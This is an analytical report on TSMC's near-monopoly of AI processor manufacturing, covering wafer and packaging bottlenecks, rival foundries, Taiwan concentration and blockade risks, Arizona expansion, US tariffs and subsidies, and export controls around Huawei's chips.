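TSMC's share of the AI processor market outside China is very likely above 90% by revenue, though the best available evidence is less exact. TSMC makes Nvidia's and AMD's main AI processors and Google's TPUs, which account for most of that market. Asked about different kinds of AI chips in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei replied that "all of them are in TSMC". He has an interest in saying so, and Huawei's AI chips, which SMIC makes, are an obvious exception.

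TSMC's capacity therefore limits AI computing as a whole. Nvidia, AMD and Google design competing chips but have them made in the same factories. When those factories are full, an extra wafer for one company means one fewer for another, and a buyer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's doesn't relieve the shortage.

### Wafers

An analyst on the July call suggested that demand for 3nm and newer processes exceeded what TSMC could supply by 30–50%, and asked whether the true gap was larger. Wei called the gap "very big" but gave no number.

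TSMC is adding three 3nm factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it announced another in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, which 张 reports should start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. TSMC already runs the 3nm process, and a new process takes far longer. Wei estimated that it takes five to seven years to develop A14, the successor to 2nm, build its factories and reach high volume.

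At a symposium earlier in 2026, TSMC presented a plan to expand 2nm capacity by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei said in July that the plan was now bigger. TSMC had also raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Wei attributed the increase first to demand and second to rising equipment prices, so not all of it will buy extra capacity.

From Wei's account, TSMC seems to rely heavily on judgement when deciding what to build and who gets the output. Customers have an incentive to ask for more than they need during a shortage, and Wei joked that each customer tells the truth but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore also talks to its customers' customers, mainly cloud companies, and checks the progress of their data centres, down to buildings and racks. It then works with chip designers on the balance between AI accelerators and the ordinary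 processors that run beside them.

Price plays a smaller part than it would in an open auction. Wei said TSMC would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold because its customers could not survive it. But this restraint has limits. TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.5% to 66.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who found TSMC increasingly explicit about its bargaining power.

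### Packaging

AI processors also need CoWoS packaging, and in July 2026 Wei said that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He later said the packaging gap was the bigger one.

TSMC doesn't report its CoWoS capacity in its quarterly results, so outside figures are estimates. In April 2024 TrendForce expected capacity to reach 40,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and perhaps nearly double in 2025, with Nvidia taking more than half. The larger capital budget raises the 2026 allotment for packaging, testing, mask-making and similar items to about $6–13 billion. Wei said test equipment was also in short supply, which is partly why the company won't give a separate figure for packaging.

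Wafer counts also overstate growth in the number of packages, because the packages are getting larger. The industry measures them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC now makes five-reticle packages in volume and is developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions, according to 张. By area alone, a 300mm wafer has room for at most 16 five-reticle packages, nine nine-reticle packages or five fourteen-reticle packages. The actual numbers are lower because rectangular packages can't fill a circular wafer. Each larger package holds more computing power, but a customer who moves from five to nine reticles needs nearly twice the wafer capacity for the same number of packages.

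TSMC is developing CoPoS, a method that replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, partly to control the cost of these sizes. 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* reports that TSMC has also found another partner for CoWoS, apparently GlobalFoundries. That would make sense, since the silicon layer beneath the chips doesn't need an advanced process.

### Memory and power

AI systems also need electricity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes from memory makers rather than TSMC. The scarcest input limits output. If there are enough wafers for ten million processors, packaging for eight million and memory for nine million, the industry can finish eight million, and more wafers won't raise that number.

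The main evidence that memory is the tighter limit is its price. TrendForce described shortages of DRAM, the memory used to build HBM, and price rises every quarter from mid-2025. Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. But memory makers charge as much as buyers will pay and TSMC apparently doesn't, so the difference in margins doesn't show which product is scarcer. Expensive memory may ease the wafer shortage slightly by reducing sales of phones and PCs. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 4% in the second quarter of 2026.

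If power were the main limit, finished processors would be piling up in warehouses. Wei says TSMC checks for this, though he would be unlikely to say so if customers had bought too much. TSMC's full factories are consistent with his account. Power may well be the limit at particular sites while packaging limits the industry's total, and power could become the main limit overall within a year or two as new packaging plants open.

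### Samsung, Intel, SMIC and Terafab

TSMC was last to 2nm, measured by when devices reached the market. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2nm-class devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while it did not expect TSMC's first until the third. But Intel's Panther Lake and Samsung's Exynos 2600 are the companies' own products, so they show that the processes work and are little evidence of whether outside customers want to use them.

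Samsung's best-known outside order is a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, announced in July 2025, that runs to the end of 2033. That averages about $2 billion a year, or a sixth of Samsung's 2025 foundry revenue. Farooqui (2026) reports in *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026* that Samsung has won other significant orders this year. TrendForce mentions base dies for HBM, the logic chips at the bottom of each memory stack, and many of these are probably for Samsung's own memory business. Yield is still a problem, and 권 reported in June that Samsung was concentrating on improving it at 2nm. TSMC's 2nm process, which only began generating sales in the second quarter, brought in about $3.2 billion in the third. Samsung's whole foundry business brought in about as much in the second quarter.

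Intel's equivalent process is 18A, and in 2024 Intel announced Microsoft as a customer for it. In October 2025 its finance chief, David Zinsner, said yields were good enough to supply products but not yet to earn the margins Intel wanted. A few months earlier, Intel had warned that it might pause or abandon the next process, 14A, if it could not find a major outside customer. An analyst on TSMC's July 2026 call said several US companies were in talks with Samsung and Intel. Intel is still outside TrendForce's top ten foundries.

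Intel's packaging looks more promising. Its EMIB-T method joins chips through small silicon bridges set into the base of the package, rather than through the large silicon layer that CoWoS commonly uses. Wei welcomed it, saying that customers who can get packaging elsewhere will buy more TSMC wafers. When asked whether packaging could also lead customers to Intel's wafers, he said the two businesses were separate, since otherwise ASE, a large packaging company, would compete with TSMC in wafers too. The comparison is weak because Intel has advanced wafer factories and ASE doesn't. For the next few years, though, Wei is probably right that EMIB-T will help TSMC more than it hurts.

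SMIC is the main manufacturer of Huawei's AI processors. It makes 7nm-class chips without the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses at its newest nodes, so it needs more processing steps, which create more chances for defects. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US export-control official, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but TrendForce attributes the increase to consumer electronics, memory, networking products and the supporting chips around AI processors, so it is not good evidence of a surge in Chinese AI processors.

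Terafab, Elon Musk's project to build a chip factory in Texas, has no yield or volume to assess. In October, Wei said TSMC was considering working with Terafab (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab*, 2026), but he insisted that TSMC would have to run any joint factory. If TSMC also sold the factory's output, those sales would add to its market share, even though Terafab began as a possible rival.

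### Whether the shortage will send customers elsewhere

A company that can't get enough wafers from TSMC has a reason to try Samsung or Intel. Both can afford to compete, Samsung with its memory profits and Intel with US government support. Wei answered in July that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". He said going from test chips to volume production takes about five years, the top of the range he implied in January.

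Wei's figure of five years is too long as a general rule. Qualcomm launched a flagship phone chip on Samsung's 4nm process in December 2021 and a version on TSMC's the following May, but it already knew both foundries, and both processes were ready. Five years fits a customer starting from nothing on a process that is still in development and has no factory built for it yet. AI companies considering Intel's 14A are close to that position. A company moving a modest product to Samsung's existing 2nm line could probably do it in two or three years if the yield were good enough.

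Even a large success for Samsung would lower TSMC's share only moderately. If Samsung's foundry revenue had been twice as high in the second quarter of 2026 and TSMC's had stayed the same, TSMC's share would have been 68.5% instead of 72.5%. TSMC's sales might not fall at all, since other customers are waiting for any wafers a departing customer gives up. For now, customers are still planning around TSMC's next process. Wei said in October that more of them were working on A14, due to enter volume production in 2028, than had been working on 2nm at the same stage.

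## Dependence on Taiwan and the attempts to reduce it

TSMC's market share measures the company's sales, wherever it makes the chips, while Taiwan's share of capacity measures how much factories on the island can make, whoever owns them. At advanced nodes, the two were closely linked until late 2024 because TSMC made all of its advanced chips in Taiwan. They can now diverge, since a new TSMC factory in Arizona adds to the company's revenue but lowers Taiwan's share of capacity.

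### Taiwan's share of capacity

| Estimate | Year measured | Chips counted | Taiwan | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | 2019 | Logic below 10nm | 92% | South Korea 8% |
| The same two organisations, 2024 | 2022 | Logic below 10nm | 69% | South Korea 31% |
| TrendForce, 2023 | 2023 | Foundry, 16/14nm and newer | 68% | US 12%, South Korea 11%, China 8% |
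| TrendForce, 2023 | 2027 (forecast) | Foundry, 16/14nm and newer | 60% | US 17% |
| Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024 | 2032 (forecast) | Logic below 10nm | 47% | US 28% |

Taiwan's share could fall from 92% to 69% without production leaving the island. Samsung expanded in South Korea between 2019 and 2022, and the two studies may also have counted Samsung's production lines differently. TrendForce's wider definition includes factories such as GlobalFoundries' plant in New York State, which makes nothing newer than 12nm.

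Capacity figures also include idle production lines, so they probably understate Taiwan's share of actual output. TSMC has roughly 90% of advanced foundry revenue. Even if a tenth of that came from Arizona, which is probably an overestimate, Taiwan would account for about 81%.

In 2020, TSMC planned to produce 20,000 wafers a month in Arizona. That is 240,000 a year, or 1.6% of the 15.0 million wafers it shipped in 2025. The company also has a factory in Japan and older ones in China and Washington State, but about 90% of its capacity is probably still in Taiwan.

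### What could stop production

A blockade would probably disrupt the factories first through their power supply. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy, and natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity. *Lights Out?* (2025), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, covers war games about a Chinese blockade. It estimates that if no ships got through, Taiwan's gas stocks would last about ten days, coal seven weeks and oil twenty weeks.

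The factories might keep running past the tenth day, because Taiwan could burn more coal and ration electricity to households before rationing it to TSMC, which uses a little under a tenth of the island's supply. But the government would have to keep prioritizing chip production over households for weeks, and even a brief power cut can ruin wafers in the middle of a process step. Output would probably fall within weeks and stop within a few months.

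Fabs also need imported gases, spare parts and light-sensitive resists. Some resists expire within months, which limits how much TSMC can stockpile. Aircraft could carry many of these supplies if flights continued, but not enough fuel for the power stations.

If the buildings were undamaged, TSMC could probably restart within weeks or months after fuel supplies resumed. Customers would wait longer, because an advanced wafer takes months to make. TSMC held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, worth about $12 billion at cost. A sudden shutdown could destroy many of the unfinished wafers in that inventory.

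Power, shipping and staffing could all fail at once in an invasion, so stockpiles would hardly help. Capturing the factories would also be of little use. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

The 2021 Boston Consulting Group study estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundry capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years now looks optimistic, because ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, sold 44 of them in 2024. If Taiwan lost 150 machines (a round number for illustration), replacing them would take all of ASML's output at that rate for more than three years.

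Earthquakes are much more common but have done far less damage. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours, and it estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion, less than 0.5% of that quarter's revenue. An earthquake in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion. A future earthquake could be more disruptive. The 1999 earthquake, which killed more than 2,400 people, cut power to the factories in Hsinchu for days, and TSMC now does much of its most advanced production in Tainan, close to other active faults.

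### What a stoppage would cost

The best-known estimates measure different things:

| Source | Event | Estimated loss | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | $490 billion | Counts only lost revenue at electronics makers |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk | Leaves out sanctions and any military response |
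| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | 5% of world output in the first year | No war between the US and China |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in the first year | The US joins in, chip production stops, and trade with China falls sharply |

Much of Bloomberg's $10 trillion estimate comes from the war and the break in trade, so it does not measure the value of Taiwan's chips. But all of these estimates predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's revenue in 2026 will be about two and a half times what it was in 2023, so the part of the loss that comes from chips is probably larger now.

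Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If TSMC supplied 90% of the new computing power and its deliveries stopped for a year, the total would grow 1.23-fold instead of 3.3-fold, leaving the world with about 37% of the AI computing it would otherwise have had. Existing data centres would keep running, so AI companies would mainly lose growth.

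### The silicon shield

Some people think the prospect of these losses protects Taiwan. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The argument is that China would hurt its own economy by attacking, because its electronics industry needs Taiwanese chips, and that the United States and its allies have a strong reason to help defend the island because they need the chips too.

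Critics point out that Beijing's claim to Taiwan is political and much older than TSMC. A government willing to accept the military and economic losses of an invasion might accept a chip shortage too. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Their proposal assumes that the industry alone is not enough to deter an invasion. The threat may not be credible, since Taiwan would be destroying its own most valuable industry, and China might invade even if it expected to lose the factories.

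US export controls have also weakened the argument about China. Chinese companies can no longer buy TSMC's best AI chips freely, so China would lose less if production stopped, while its American competitors would lose more. The argument that allies would help Taiwan is more persuasive, but it depends on those allies continuing to need Taiwan. TSMC's expansion abroad is therefore controversial in Taiwan. In 2025 former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of handing TSMC to the United States as a protection fee.

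The silicon shield probably adds something to deterrence, mostly through the allies. Its effect is impossible to measure because the absence of an attack also has military and political explanations.

### Arizona

TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020 as a single $12 billion factory for 5nm chips, with production due in 2024. In December 2022 it added a second factory, raised the total to $40 billion and upgraded the first to 4nm. In 2023 it postponed the first factory to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, but production began in late 2024. In April 2024 TSMC had announced a third factory, which took the total above $65 billion (TSMC, 2024). It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion.

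| Arizona plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3nm | Building complete, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2nm and A16 | Under construction since April 2025, equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fab 4 | 2nm and A16 | Early construction began by April 2026 |
| Fab 5 | 2nm or newer | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 |
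| First packaging plant | – | Early construction began by April 2026 |

(A16 is a version of TSMC's 2nm technology that supplies power from the back of the chip.)

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment dates for Fab 3, and the fourth quarter of 2026 for Fab 2. If Fab 3 also takes about nine months to a year to go from equipment to volume production, it will start volume production in the second half of 2028.

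The investment totals are less certain than the early factories. Wei said in July, when asked for a timetable for the newest $100 billion, that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule because the pace would depend on the market and customers. He expected the money to pay for "four or more" plants and agreed that this included packaging. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, however, describes all four as wafer fabs.

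President Trump raised the number again at the Fab 5 ceremony, saying that TSMC had added another $100 billion, for a total of $365 billion. Wei joked at the ceremony that he had to add another $100 billion each time he met the president. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported the increase as an announcement by Wei. TSMC then said that the total was still $265 billion, according to *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026).

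Manufacturing abroad is more expensive, but TSMC can afford it. The company expects its new overseas factories to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. Two to three points of its second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion is about $0.8–1.2 billion, and its gross margin that quarter was still 67.7%.

### What Arizona still needs from Taiwan

Fab 1 makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors, but these still go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported in April that TSMC had begun early construction of its own packaging plant. Amkor, a US packaging company, is building another nearby and plans to start production in early 2028. Until one of these plants opens, losing access to Taiwan would also interrupt the supply of AI processors from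 Arizona, unless a packaging company elsewhere could take over the work.

Once TSMC has built all the factories it has announced, Arizona should have about 30% of its capacity for 2nm and newer processes, according to the City of Phoenix. Wei gave the same percentage in April 2025, when the Arizona plan was $100 billion smaller. Either TSMC's plans for Taiwan have grown at a similar rate or the figure is out of date. Either way, most of the newest capacity would stay in Taiwan, as would most of the research on the next process.

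### Japan, Germany and Taiwan itself

TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, Japan, began volume production in late 2024. It makes mature chips, and TSMC is expanding its capacity for image sensors. TSMC now plans to make advanced 3nm chips at the second Kumamoto factory. Japan has offered up to about ¥1.2 trillion in subsidies for the two factories.

The factory in Dresden, Germany, will do little to reduce dependence on Taiwan for AI chips. It is a joint venture with Bosch, Infineon and NXP that will use processes between 28nm and 12nm, with production planned for late 2027. In TSMC's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab*, NXP's chief executive said the factory was meant to serve Europe's car and industrial markets. Those industries suffered badly in the last chip shortage, so the factory may still be worth having.

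TSMC plans to build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, according to 张. Taiwan would get about 70% of the new plants, though the plants differ in size.

Taiwan's government also limits how quickly advanced technology can leave. TSMC needs its approval for large foreign investments, and *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026) reported one such approval in July. Officials long followed an "N-1" rule, which required foreign factories to be at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (Electronics360, 2025) reported that the government was planning tighter controls, and late that year officials described a two-generation gap, "N-2".

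The effect of N-2 depends on what officials count as a generation. If Fab 3 starts making 2nm chips in late 2028, TSMC's newest process in Taiwan will be A14. N-2 would delay Fab 3 if officials count A14 as one generation ahead of 2nm, but would hardly affect TSMC's plans if they count A16 separately, which would put A14 two generations ahead. 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026) reports that the Arizona site will eventually also make A14 chips.

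### Tariffs, the trade agreement and public money

The United States has used threats and subsidies to increase domestic chipmaking. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips under section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The tariff exempted chips for US data centres, research and several other uses. It mainly targeted chips such as Nvidia's H200 that pass through the United States on their way to China, and it let the government collect a quarter of their value. Trump said he might impose broader chip tariffs later.

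The next day, the United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement with these main terms:

- Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in US chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees.
- The general US tariff on Taiwanese goods would fall from 20% to 15%.
- A Taiwanese company building a US chip factory could import 2.5 times that factory's planned capacity free of section 232 tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once it was finished.

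The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency powers law behind the general tariff didn't authorise tariffs. The chip tariff rests on a separate law, Section 232, so the ruling left it in place.

The import allowance gives TSMC a strong reason to keep building in the United States. If Arizona had 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2nm and newer chips, the allowance would cover another 45%, and tariffs could apply to at most the remaining 25%. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible.

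TSMC's direct US grant is worth up to $6.6 billion, or 2.5% of the $265 billion total. The investment tax credit is probably worth far more. Congress raised it to 35% in 2025, so the credit on a $20 billion factory could reach $7 billion if all the spending qualified. As the law stood then, construction had to begin by the end of 2026, which may help explain why TSMC broke ground on Fab 5 in December.

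The US government supported Intel differently. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants that it had already awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat, but it received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling the factories. The money helps Intel keep competing, but it doesn't solve the foundry's lack of outside customers.

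### Export controls and the Huawei chips

Dependence on one foundry also makes it easier for the US government to enforce export controls. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States can restrict chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC, Samsung and Intel use both. A Chinese company that designs an advanced AI chip still needs a manufacturer, and officials can block most of the good options by regulating these three companies. TSMC also receives the full layout of each chip, so it is well placed to notice a suspicious one.

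In 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a chip made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC had apparently made the chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and notified the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

A March 2025 CSIS report by Gregory Allen cited government officials who said that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two of them, so the stock was enough for about a million processors before losses in packaging. That is about five times the maximum that Kessler, the US export-control official, estimated for Huawei's own output in 2025, so one false customer may have supplied several years' worth of production.

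In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7nm and below. A broader rule followed in January 2025. It tells foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless they have good evidence otherwise. An approved designer can overcome the presumption. So can a trusted foundry or packaging company that confirms the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, and a high-end phone processor from 2023 has about 19 billion.)

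The transistor limit is a sensible response because it depends less on what a customer says about itself. Checking the whole package also makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting a large processor into several small chips. But the rule still relies on foundries and packaging companies to check honestly, and it does nothing about the chips Huawei already has.

The Huawei case is evidence against relying on TSMC's vigilance alone, since an outside laboratory found the problem after the chips had left the factory. It is weaker evidence against the usefulness of concentrating production in one company, because once officials knew about the problem, they could close the main route with a single order. If Samsung and Intel win more customers for advanced chips, the chip supply will be safer from a disaster in Taiwan, but officials will have more customers and factories to watch.
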